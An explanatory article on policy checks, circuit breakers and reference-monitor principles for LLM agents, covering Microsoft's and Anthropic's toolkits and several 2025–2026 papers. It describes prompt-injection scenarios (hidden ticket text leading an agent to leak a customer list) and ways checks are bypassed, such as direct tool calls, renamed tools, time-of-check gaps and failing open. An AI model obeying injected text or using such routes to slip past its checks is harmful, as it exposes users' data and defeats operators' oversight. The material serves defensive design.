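# Policy checks and circuit breakers for LLM agents: what application-layer governance can and cannot prevent

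## Background: what an agent toolkit controls and how its controls are judged

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. The model itself only produces text, and the agent toolkit, a library that runs or wraps the loop, turns that text into actions. Because tool calls already pass through the toolkit, developers tend to put their safety controls there. Some controls check a call against rules before it runs. Others end a run that has gone on too long, spent too much or failed too often.

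A company's support agent might have four tools: read_database, send_slack_message, send_email and delete_file. It would read customers' messages, look up their accounts, answer by email, alert staff on Slack and delete old attachments. The tool names come from *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, Microsoft's list of what its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library of agent controls, does not do. The four tools are ordinary, but together they could leak a customer list or destroy records.

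### The path of a tool call

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a software kit for building agents that runs a typical loop. The model receives the user's prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and the history so far. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The kit runs each requested tool and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

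Suppose a customer writes that the company charged her twice and asks for a corrected invoice. The agent has looked up her account and is about to email her. The email passes through six places where something could stop it or at least limit the damage.

1. The application puts the customer's message into the prompt. Software can screen the message before the model reads it.
2. The model produces a call to send_email, with an address and a body. So far the call is a piece of text and nothing has happened in the world. The toolkit can simply discard it.
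3. The toolkit reads the function name and the arguments and prepares to run the function. A pre-execution check belongs here. A policy engine evaluates the rules and returns a verdict (allow, deny, or escalate to a person), and the enforcement point, the place in the code that would otherwise run the function, carries the verdict out.
4. The function opens a connection to the mail system. The operating system can refuse the connection. So can a gateway, a separate process that the company has placed on the route.
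5. The mail system receives the request, examines the credential and the recipient, and accepts or rejects it.
6. The result travels back, and the toolkit adds it to the text that the model will read next. The email has gone by now. The toolkit can still withhold the result from the model, or end the run.

Microsoft's published specification for agent controls names eight interception points: agent startup and shutdown, the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and the final output. These cover the agent's own software thoroughly, but the host application carries out the verdict at all eight, so none of them covers the network or the mail system.

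The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents find and call tools. A tool server sends its list of tools, the model picks one, the client sends the request and the server executes it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the protocol has no built-in step to check whether a given agent may make a given call with the arguments supplied.

### Why an instruction in the prompt enforces nothing

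The easiest control to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "never send one customer's data to another". Microsoft calls such instructions "useful, but they aren't enforceable", because the model receives them in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. If the double-charged customer's message contained a hidden request for the full customer list, the model would receive that request and the company's rule as parts of one text.

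Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the data never runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on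 their behalf.

Legitimate companies can also be attackers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this as an anti-abuse measure and says it will stop.

In an internal test described in *Securing MCP*, Microsoft relied only on safety instructions in the prompt and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67% across 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. Newer models do far better on their makers' own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which about 0.05% of direct attacks in the chat succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. The two companies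 ran different attacks, so their numbers do not measure a trend. The gap between OpenAI's two figures matters more for the support agent, which constantly handles messages from strangers. If attempts succeeded independently at 3.77%, an attacker who made twenty would get at least one through about 54% of the time (1 − 0.9623²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who sees what failed can do better than 54%.

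So a prompt instruction usefully lowers the frequency of bad calls, but it doesn't reduce the harm that the worst possible call can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the tools, and to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards that contain no language model. For the support agent, this means assuming that anyone who can write to the help desk can call all four tools, and then asking which actions other software would block.

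### Judging an action and judging a run

A pre-execution check evaluates one proposed action before it runs. For example, it can deny a send_email call if the address is not in the customer's record. In Anthropic's toolkit, the developer does this with a hook, a function that runs before the tool and can block it. If the hook blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The denial stops only that call, so the agent keeps running and spending money, and it can propose another call.

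Some failures also occur without any bad action. Suppose the mail system is slow and returns an error after sending an invoice, so the agent keeps retrying. Each retry passes the check because it sends the right invoice to the right customer, and the customer receives forty copies. *Securing MCP* describes a larger version, in which an agent keeps retrying a failing tool server until the services behind it also fail.

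Some controls apply to the run as a whole rather than to a single action. A hard limit ends the run when it reaches a fixed cap on turns, tool calls, tokens, money or time. A circuit breaker blocks further calls after a threshold of failures or anomalies, and later tests whether to resume. (The term "circuit breakers" also refers to a separate method of training models to interrupt their own harmful outputs.) These controls are less precise than a check on a single action. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that repairs failing software tests in four turns: it runs the tests, reads the files, edits the code and re-runs the tests, and reports. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent just before the edit, though nothing was wrong with the edit. The same cap would not prevent harm in the first two turns, when a single call to delete_file can be enough to cause it.

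### Anderson's three tests

Security engineers judge checking mechanisms by a standard much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel of computer-security experts for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel was worried about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can write programs. To defend against them, the report proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. The support agent's row might allow it to read the customer table, post to the staff Slack channel, email the customer on the ticket and delete old attachments from the file store.

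The report required the checking mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

The first fails for the support agent if any route to the mail system avoids the check. A developer might add a nightly summary that calls the mail library directly. Or the company might give the agent a fifth tool that runs shell commands, and a script written by the model could then send mail without calling send_email. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, observe that a monitor at the tool layer receives only the actions an agent declares, so "always invoked" becomes an assumption about how the system was deployed. *Tether* (2026) adds that earlier monitors for agents rely on structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, which terminal commands do not supply. Anderson's panel similarly thought a secure query system feasible on existing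 machines, given trustworthy builders, as long as users could only run queries and not write programs. That restriction roughly describes an agent with four narrow tools, but not one with a shell.

Tamper-proofing depends on what the agent, or an attacker steering it, can alter. If delete_file can reach the folder that holds the rules, the support agent fails this test however good the rules are. Passing requires a trust boundary, a line across which one component cannot read or change another except through a checked interface. Two modules in one Python program usually have no such line between them. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each call before Python runs the tool. According to the paper, the monitor's boundary relies on the identity of objects inside the process and "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". It holds against an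 agent that can only propose calls, but not against hostile code already running in the same process. The proxy in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs in a separate process from the model. The model often runs on a provider's servers anyway, so this separation helps only if the proxy is also separate from any code the agent can run.

People tend to skip the size requirement. Anderson's reason for it was that nobody can justify certifying a system without establishing that the mechanism works in every case. The report's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the whole operating system as part of the mechanism would solve that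 problem but fail the size requirement, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The panel thought attack exercises could find flaws but could not replace analysis, because a failed attack doesn't show whether flaws remain.

For the support agent, a rule that compares the recipient with the address on the customer's record takes a few lines, and a tester could cover its cases. But the rule is only part of the trusted computing base, which is all the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Agenra*'s core has machine-checked proofs, yet Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and dispatches calls, the compiler and runtime of the proof language, and the application's own descriptions of what each tool does. Hempel and colleagues instead run the whole agent in a small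 virtual machine. They trust the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer, and treat the agent and its model as possibly hostile.

A mechanism enforces only the rules it has, so it could pass all three tests and still allow an email that should not be sent. In Microsoft's example, if the rules permit both read_database and send_slack_message, an agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel without breaking either rule.

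### Who must behave correctly

Anderson's tests also give a practical way to tell two kinds of control apart, by asking who has to behave correctly for a rule to hold. Suppose the rule is that the support agent must never delete a customer's record.

The company can use application-layer governance, which means writing the rule into the agent's own software, as a library or as middleware (code that sits between the model's output and the tools). The rule then holds if the developer has connected the check to every tool that can touch the records, the library has no relevant fault, and nothing has altered the process in which it runs. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) labels the guarantees of several large vendors' toolkits "developer-dependent" for this reason, though in a table that recommends the paper's own design. Microsoft describes its toolkit as application-layer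 middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation.

Alternatively, the company can give the agent a database account that has no right to delete. The database then rejects any deletion from that account, whatever software sent it, including a copy of the agent with the checking library removed. This is a protocol-level guarantee, meaning that the receiving side refuses any request that breaks the rule. It no longer depends on the agent's developer or the model, but it still depends on the database working correctly, the administrator setting the account's rights correctly, and whoever guards the more powerful accounts keeping them secure.

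The drawback of this independence is that the receiver gets a request and a credential, but usually none of the conversation behind them. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack credential that is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Slack receives the same kind of request in both cases. The toolkit can track what the agent has read, but a fault or an attacker in the agent's process can switch it off. Gateways and operating-system controls fall between the toolkit and the receiver, outside the agent's process but still on the sender's side of the network.

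## How a policy check stops a tool call before it runs

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit on April 2, 2026. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages, which range from agent identities to controls on training, but the core is a policy engine that checks each action before it runs. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which defines where in the agent's loop the checks happen, what information they receive and what the application must do with the result. ACS is now the policy layer of the toolkit's version 5.0, which is still in public preview.

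### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose the support agent proposes a call to send_email. The toolkit first has to intercept the call. In the simplest arrangement, from Microsoft's *Ship agents to production without losing sleep*, the developer passes the mail function and a policy file to a wrapper, govern(), and gives the agent the wrapped function it returns. The wrapped function checks every call against the policy before running it. The toolkit can also hook into places where a framework already lets outside code run, such as LangChain's callback handlers. Either way, a direct call to the original mail function from elsewhere in the program bypasses the check.

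The software then describes the call in a form that rules can work on. In ACS, Microsoft gives this description five parts:

- the interception point, which here is the moment before a tool call;
- the target, meaning the thing under judgement, which here is the address and body of the email;
- the tool's name, with its clearance level and security labels;
- a snapshot of the wider context, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals;
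- annotations, which are findings from classifiers or other services that ran before the rules.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* stores nothing between calls, so the host (the application that runs the agent) supplies a new snapshot for each one. As a result, according to the specification, the same rules, snapshot and supporting evidence always produce the same verdict. But the engine cannot check whether the snapshot is complete. If the host fails to record that a customer has not proved her identity, a rule about unverified customers will never apply to her.

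Next the policy engine evaluates its rules, without using a language model. The toolkit accepts rules written in YAML, Rego or Cedar. YAML is a plain data format, in which each rule is an entry with a name, a condition and an action. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and expresses rules as logical conditions on structured data. Cedar, from Amazon, is a language for specifying who may do what to which resource.

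One rule can allow a call that another denies, so the engine also needs a way to settle conflicts. A Microsoft sample for .NET offers four: any denial wins, any permission wins, the highest-priority rule wins, or the rule with the narrowest scope wins. The choice can change whether the call runs. Under "any permission wins", a broad rule that lets the support agent use email would override a narrow rule against emailing a competitor.

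The verdict in ACS is allow, warn, deny or escalate. A policy can also change the call, for instance by removing a secret from the body of the email and allowing the rest to be sent.

These steps only return a verdict, and Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* makes the host responsible for enforcing it. In the .NET sample, an "if" statement stops the code before the tool call if the result is not "allowed". Without that statement, tools would run even when the engine denied them. The govern() wrapper avoids this mistake by raising an error itself. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build an agent runtime around the same separation between what a model proposes and what the host authorises, though they claim no formal guarantee for it.

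When a call is blocked, the model gets the wrapper's error in place of the tool's result. The error gives the rule's name and description, and their wording matters because the model uses it to plan its next step. In Microsoft's own example, the rule denies destructive operations outright, but its description reads "Destructive operations require human approval", so an agent might seek an approval that would change nothing. The toolkit's plug-in for Strands, another agent framework, has a separate verdict for redirection, called "steer". Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that the policy's author can attach guidance for the model to this verdict.

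### A rule against outside email

A tutorial from Microsoft uses an agent that may email colleagues but not anyone outside the company. The tutorial's Rego policy allows calls by default. It denies a call if the check is happening before a tool call, the tool's name is send_email, and the recipient's address ends in @example.net. The denial includes a message that the policy blocks external recipients.

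The domain example.net stands in for the outside world here, which is fine for a tutorial. Deployed as written, though, the policy would block one outside domain and allow all the others. A policy closer to the intention names the addresses that are acceptable and denies the rest:

```rego
package staff_agent.email

import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "no_rule_allows_this"}

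verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.tool.name == "send_email"
    endswith(lower(input.policy_target.value.to), "@ourcompany.example")
}
```

An email to a colleague meets both conditions, so the engine returns "allow". An email to a stranger fails the second, so the default applies and the engine returns "deny". A call to delete_file fails the first condition, so the engine denies it too, even though nobody thought about files when writing the policy.

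The two versions also behave differently when the tool changes. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing field has no value, so the rule containing it doesn't apply. If an update to the mail tool renamed the field "to" as "recipient", the tutorial's prohibition would silently stop matching and every email would go out. The stricter policy would block all email, including email to colleagues, and users would soon notice.

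The stricter policy checks one field, so it is correct only if that field holds a single address and the tool has no separate field for copies. The support agent needs a different rule because its customers are all outsiders. That rule would require the recipient to be the address on the customer's record. The host would have to fetch that address from the database, because an address taken from the conversation would be the one given in the last message, which could be false.

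### When no rule gives an answer

The toolkit's policy file sets what happens when no rule matches. Microsoft's introductory YAML example sets the default to "allow", while the .NET sample sets it to "deny". According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit allows everything if no policy is loaded. If an error occurs while the toolkit is evaluating a policy, it denies the call.

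A crash in the policy engine stops the agent, but a forgotten policy folder lets every action through. Microsoft describes a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, so the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" even though no rule is in force. The permissive default presumably helps teams add the toolkit to a working agent without breaking it. For production, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies every action that no rule explicitly allows, and a command that reports which policies are loaded.

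A policy check fails closed if it denies the call when the check itself breaks, and it has default deny if it denies any call that no rule allows. A system can have either property without the other. The Strands plug-in always denies a call when no rule matches, but the developer chooses whether the plug-in responds to an error by raising it, denying the call or letting the call proceed. If the developer chooses to let the call proceed, the plug-in has default deny but fails open.

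Failing open can be reasonable. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added checks to an airline-booking agent and let a call through whenever a check crashed, so that bugs in the checks would not block legitimate bookings. That makes sense in an experiment on how checks affect an agent's success, but in a deployed system, anyone who could make a check crash could bypass it.

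### The order of checks in Anthropic's kit

Anthropic's agent kit lets a developer intervene at a fixed sequence of points and has no separate specification for policies. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sets out the order. A requested call first goes through the developer's hooks, then deny rules, then "ask" rules, which send the call for confirmation. The call then goes through the permission mode, a general setting for how freely the agent may act, and then the allow rules. If the call is still undecided, it goes to canUseTool, another function the developer writes, which can prompt a user for a decision.

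Prohibitions come early in this order, and a hook that has already returned "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules. If several hooks disagree, Anthropic's kit gives denial priority over every other answer. Microsoft's toolkit offers this rule as one of four settings. Because the rule is built into Anthropic's kit, a developer using it can't accidentally choose a setting in which any permission wins.

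A hook that returns an empty answer has made no decision, and the call passes to the next step. The later steps therefore determine what happens to a call that nobody anticipated. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the kit runs any call that no hook, deny rule or ask rule has caught, which amounts to default allow. In other configurations, the call can reach canUseTool.

An earlier step can also keep a check in canUseTool from running. Suppose the developer compares recipients there, and a colleague later adds an allow rule for send_email to avoid some approval prompts. The allow rule approves the email first, so the comparison never runs. Anthropic's TypeScript kit prints a warning when a configuration is likely to have this effect. A rule that must hold for every call belongs in a deny rule or in a hook that the agent waits for, which is the default for hooks.

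### Why lists of forbidden names are weak

The simplest policies match on the name of a tool or action. Microsoft's introductory example denies any action whose type is "drop", "delete" or "truncate", requires approval for email, and allows everything else. If the policy matches only those exact words, it would not stop the support agent's call to delete_file.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists a related weakness, "tool aliasing", in which a tool registered under an unexpected name isn't matched by rules that refer to its usual name. This can happen without an attacker, such as when two teams wrap the same mail library under different names or a tool server renames a function in an update. Agent identifiers cause the same problem. The toolkit's Python and .NET versions use identifiers that begin with "did:mesh", while the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use "did:agentmesh",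 so a prohibition written for the first prefix does not apply to agents with the second.

Microsoft suggests matching patterns instead of exact tool names, which catches more variants but still only those that someone foresaw. Default deny also blocks calls to tools whose names no one foresaw. However, every new tool then stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it, and people under deadline pressure tend to write broad rules.

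Default deny also can't fix a rule that allows a known tool to do too much. If the policy allows a tool that runs arbitrary database queries, the engine can infer almost nothing from the tool's name about what a particular call will do, so the rule has to check the arguments, as the email rule does. For read_database, the rule could allow only read queries on the tables the support agent needs. Better still, the developer can replace the general tool with one that looks up a single customer, which leaves fewer ways to write the rule incorrectly.

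### The checked call has to be the call that runs

A policy check evaluates a description of a tool call, and the tool then runs the call itself. Security engineers call the interval between these two steps the gap between time of check and time of use. The check misses anything that changes during that interval.

The arguments are the most obvious part of a call that can change after the check. For example, another piece of middleware might expand an approved nickname into a full email address. Putting the check after every step that can alter the call prevents this. In Microsoft's .NET sample, the code that runs the tool uses the arguments returned by the check, not the ones the model originally wrote. This is the right pattern, and it is essential when a policy edits the call, because a host that accepted the verdict but ran the original arguments would send out any secret the policy had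 removed. However, the tool's name is written by hand in a second place in the sample, so the developer has to keep the two copies the same. Other code in the agent's process could also change an approved call in memory.

What a tool call's arguments refer to can change between the check and the call, even if the arguments stay the same. A file path can lead to a different file by the time the tool opens it. A booking that was eligible for cancellation during the check may no longer be eligible when the cancellation runs, if another agent or a human clerk has changed it. The checks by Reddy and colleagues read the database and then let the original call run. In their benchmark, each run has its own simulated database, so nothing outside the run can change it. A live system would need to do the check and the change in one database transaction. A long wait, such as for a person's approval,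 leaves more time for changes, so it is safer to run the check again afterwards.

### Microsoft's 60-prompt test

Microsoft reports a 26.67% violation rate for prompt instructions and 0.00% with enforcement. According to Microsoft's *Benchmark*, the baseline allowed 12 of the 45 prohibited requests, which gives the 26.67% rate. Those 45 consisted of 15 direct commands (such as deleting a database table), 15 attempts to override the instructions, and 15 requests that relied on false authority or invented emergencies. The baseline and the enforced version both allowed all 15 legitimate requests.

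The baseline's 26.67% appears to be a property of the simulation, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the rate at which real models break rules in their prompts. Microsoft describes the baseline as a program that "simulates an LLM" with a safety prompt, and gives rough rates at which it catches different kinds of attack. The average response time in both arms was 0.02 milliseconds. In its own latency tests, Microsoft puts a typical call to a language model at 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so a live model is very unlikely to have produced these answers. Microsoft's developer blog nevertheless presents the 26.67% as the result of "relying on the model to follow rules".

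The rules and the test prompts are in the same project and, whichever came first, they match so closely that the 0% was nearly guaranteed. The enforced agent could run only SELECT queries, which read from a database without changing it, and could read files only in one directory. The legitimate prompts asked for SELECT queries, analytics, file reads and directory listings, while the prohibited ones asked mostly for changes, deletions and system commands. *Agent Control Plane* (2025), the package page of an earlier project by the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, presents the same result as "100% Safety Enforcement", but it is closer to the result of a unit test, which checks that code does what its author meant.

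Even if the 45 prompts had been a random sample of attacks, a perfect score would not rule out a 6% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence. If a control fails on a fraction *p* of attacks, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failure in 45 trials is (1 − *p*)⁴⁵. This chance is about one in sixteen when *p* is 6%, and drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 6.4%. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. With only 15 legitimate prompts, seeing no wrongful denials is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

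A deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same call every time, so the only uncertainty is about calls the test left out. Real attackers make this uncertainty more serious because they don't choose calls at random. An attacker who finds an untested call that gets past the rule can repeat it, or can combine calls that the rules allow individually. A fixed list of prompts can't measure that risk, however long it is.

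In another test, Microsoft compared a defensive prompt with an ACS rule written in Rego. The rule withheld customer records with labels such as "vip" or "restricted" after the tool had fetched them and before the agent could use them. The defensive prompt lowered the violation rate from 8% to 6%, and the ACS rule lowered it to zero, including in subject areas for which nobody had written new code. This is better evidence than the 60 prompts because it includes cases the rule wasn't built for. But every subject area supplied the same label in the same format, so the rule only had to read it, and Microsoft did not test mislabeled records.

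### Checks that made an airline agent more successful

Reddy and colleagues found that a policy check improved both safety and usefulness in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers and the scoring depends on the final state of the database. The airline's tools are permissive. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, and the rules about which reservations qualify are only in a document that the model has to follow. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

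Each of the four added checks, called gates, is a small function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". One gate blocks cancellations that break the fare rules. The others cover baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records the agent hasn't read. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

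The main experiment ran 50 tasks five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The gates raised the success rate from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). A repetition with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gate looks up the facts in the database, so the customer's false claims don't affect the result of the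 check.

The individual gates were of very uneven quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was as deterministic as the cancellation gate, and the same people wrote it from the same policy document. The table leaves out violations that no gate caught, so 100% means only that every block was right, and the gate may still have missed violations.

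The gates also helped a stronger model, gpt-5.2. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the experiment was not repeated, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates blocked something in 43 of that model's 250 runs, so it too attempted changes that the gates treated as forbidden. The gates made results worse on three tasks. With the smaller model, one task failed all five times while the agent kept running into the same rejection, and a check that looks only at a single call cannot end that loop.

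The gates did not help where the tools already enforced their own rules. In the benchmark's retail section, a forbidden cancellation already produces an error. Adding gates there changed the number of successful runs from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64, a difference within chance. Reddy and colleagues conclude that in such a case the gate is redundant and the rule belongs in the tool.

It is hard to tell how far the airline result generalises. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and when they repeated the experiment, they used new runs of those tasks, not new tasks. They did not try a more forceful prompt. The agent also receives an explanation with each rejection, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block. The gate's guarantee is narrower than the success rate but more certain, because the forbidden change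 does not happen as long as the gate runs and encodes the rule correctly.

### Scanning arguments for known attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a check that searches the arguments of every tool call for signs of an attack. Unlike a gate for airline cancellations, it doesn't need someone who knows the airline's rules. The software patches the libraries an agent uses to communicate with its model, so the developer only has to add two lines of code. When the model requests a tool, the patch holds the call and sends it to a separate service.

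The service first extracts all the text from the arguments, including deeply nested text. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for threats such as database injection, access to password files and leaks of personal data. Finally, it applies any policies the developer has added. The content of a call counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous query under a harmless name still gets attention. If the arguments are nested too deeply to examine in full, the service treats the call as suspicious.

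Yuan and colleagues tested this on 48 attacks, and the service blocked all of them. By the same arithmetic as in Microsoft's test, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. The attacks came from published catalogues and benchmarks and fall largely into the same categories as the patterns. Yuan and colleagues accept that the service may miss new variants, and it also does not cover calls that bypass the patched libraries.

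In a larger test for wrongful blocks, the service flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that used "OR" in a condition, which resembles a common injection technique. At that rate, an agent fleet that makes 10,000 calls a day would trigger 120 false alarms daily. A developer can relax the pattern for a particular tool, but this also weakens the check against real injections through that tool.

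A pattern scanner works immediately on unfamiliar tools, but it would allow an agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket because nothing in that call looks like an attack. A gate that enforces the airline's rules catches the cancellation but would miss a database injection in any tool it doesn't cover.

### What the latency figures leave out

Microsoft's launch announcement said that policy decisions would take under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of actions. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) supports this for the policy engine alone, with a median of 0.0086 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 0.032. With 100 rules, the median was still about 0.02 milliseconds. Turning on trust checks, privilege checks and a tamper-evident log raised the median to 0.069 milliseconds and the 99th percentile to 0.416, which is above the promised limit. Most of the extra time went into writing the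 log.

Microsoft ran these tests inside one process, with no network or disk reads. Yuan and colleagues timed the round trip to their separate service and got a median of 8.3 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times Microsoft's figure for the policy engine. (Their text and chart give different 99th percentiles, 23.1 and 20.8 milliseconds.) Their service was also deployed locally, and one in another data centre would take longer. For messages between agents on different machines, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for cryptography and the network.

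These delays are small compared with a model call that takes a second, but the measurements leave out larger ones. The support agent's email rule needs the customer's address, so a database lookup has to finish before the engine can start. A classifier that supplies annotations adds its own running time, and a language model used for the same purpose can take as long as the agent's own model. A wrongful denial adds even more time, because the agent has to read the rejection and plan again, which takes at least one more model call. At 8.3 milliseconds per check, an extra one-second call takes as long as about 120 checks, so most agents' speed will depend more on the accuracy of the rules than on the speed of the engine.

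## Rules that depend on earlier actions and on where data came from

The checks described so far evaluate each call separately. Microsoft's example of a leak gets past them because the agent is allowed to both read the customer database and post to Slack. For now, Microsoft suggests scanning outgoing text for patterns that look like personal data. Such a scan would catch a column of email addresses but miss a sentence naming three customers who are behind on their payments. Microsoft says it is building policies that evaluate sequences of actions. Developers can already write such rules themselves, because the snapshots in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can include earlier tool calls.

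### A rule with two states

One bit of memory is enough to stop this leak. The rule marks each run "clean" at the start and "exposed" once the agent reads customer data. An outside message is any email, or any Slack message to a channel that people outside the support team can read.

| State | Proposed call | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Outside message | Allow | Clean |
| Clean | read_database | Allow | Exposed |
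| Exposed | read_database | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Outside message | Deny | Exposed |

Suppose a ticket contains a hidden instruction to post the customer list in a channel shared with partner companies, and the model follows it. The call to read_database goes through, and the state becomes "exposed". When the agent then proposes the Slack message, the rule denies it, and it would also deny an attempt to email the list. The rule doesn't depend on detecting the injection or finding customer data in the message, so it would also work if the agent had translated or encoded the list.

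When the agent reads the account of the customer whom the company charged twice, the state becomes "exposed". The rule then stops the agent from emailing her the corrected invoice. Answering customers about their accounts is most of this agent's job, so the company would soon turn the rule off.

A better rule tracks whose records the agent has read and allows an email only if all of those records belong to the recipient. This lets the agent send the corrected invoice but still stops it from sending the full customer list. But if the agent handles a second ticket in the same run, the rule blocks the second customer's email as well, because the first customer's record is still in the text the model reads. Starting a new run for each ticket solves this. Other agents have no such boundary between jobs, so they need either rules that track data in more detail or a way to keep data out of the text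 the model reads.

### Sapien writes a policy for each task

A developer can write the support agent's rule in advance because that agent has one job. A general assistant has many, so the right rule depends on the user's request. Sending money is correct if the user asked for a refund, but it is theft if she asked for a summary of her inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an engine that uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text that the agent reads later cannot influence the initial policy.

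A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, much as a regular expression describes permitted strings. It can require calls to happen in a certain order, and it can allow alternatives, repetition, and interleaving of the steps of two subtasks. It can also store the result of one call and compare a later call with it. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy lets the agent read the invoices and then pay Acme an amount that appears in them. It blocks a payment to anyone else, a payment of an amount that isn't in the invoices, and any payment before the agent reads the invoices.

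The engine compiles the policy into an automaton, which works like the two-state table but has more states and also stores values. Some calls fit more than one interpretation. For example, if the agent has two email subtasks and searches the inbox, the search could belong to either one. Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call rules one out, and denies any call that no remaining interpretation permits.

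For some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the necessary steps aren't known in advance. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and generates the missing part after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence the policy, though Tiffany and colleagues point out that such a person could add a malicious task anyway.

Sapien has no formal proof that a policy matches what the user wants. Tiffany and colleagues call this requirement an informal invariant, and they rely on the model that writes the policy to satisfy it. To test the policies, they assumed the attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. They settled most cases with automated checks and an adversarial agent that searched for such a sequence, and judged the rest by hand.

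On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A list of permitted tools, also generated for each task, ruled out 83–87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. The researchers designed attacks for it that use the tools the task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these 212 attacks, and the tool list ruled out 32.4%. AgentDojo therefore overstates how well tool lists would work against an attacker who studies the task.

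On each benchmark, more than 80% of the surviving attacks depended on the meaning of text. One attacker wanted to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary that the agent was supposed to write anyway. A rule about tools and file names can't distinguish that summary from an honest one.

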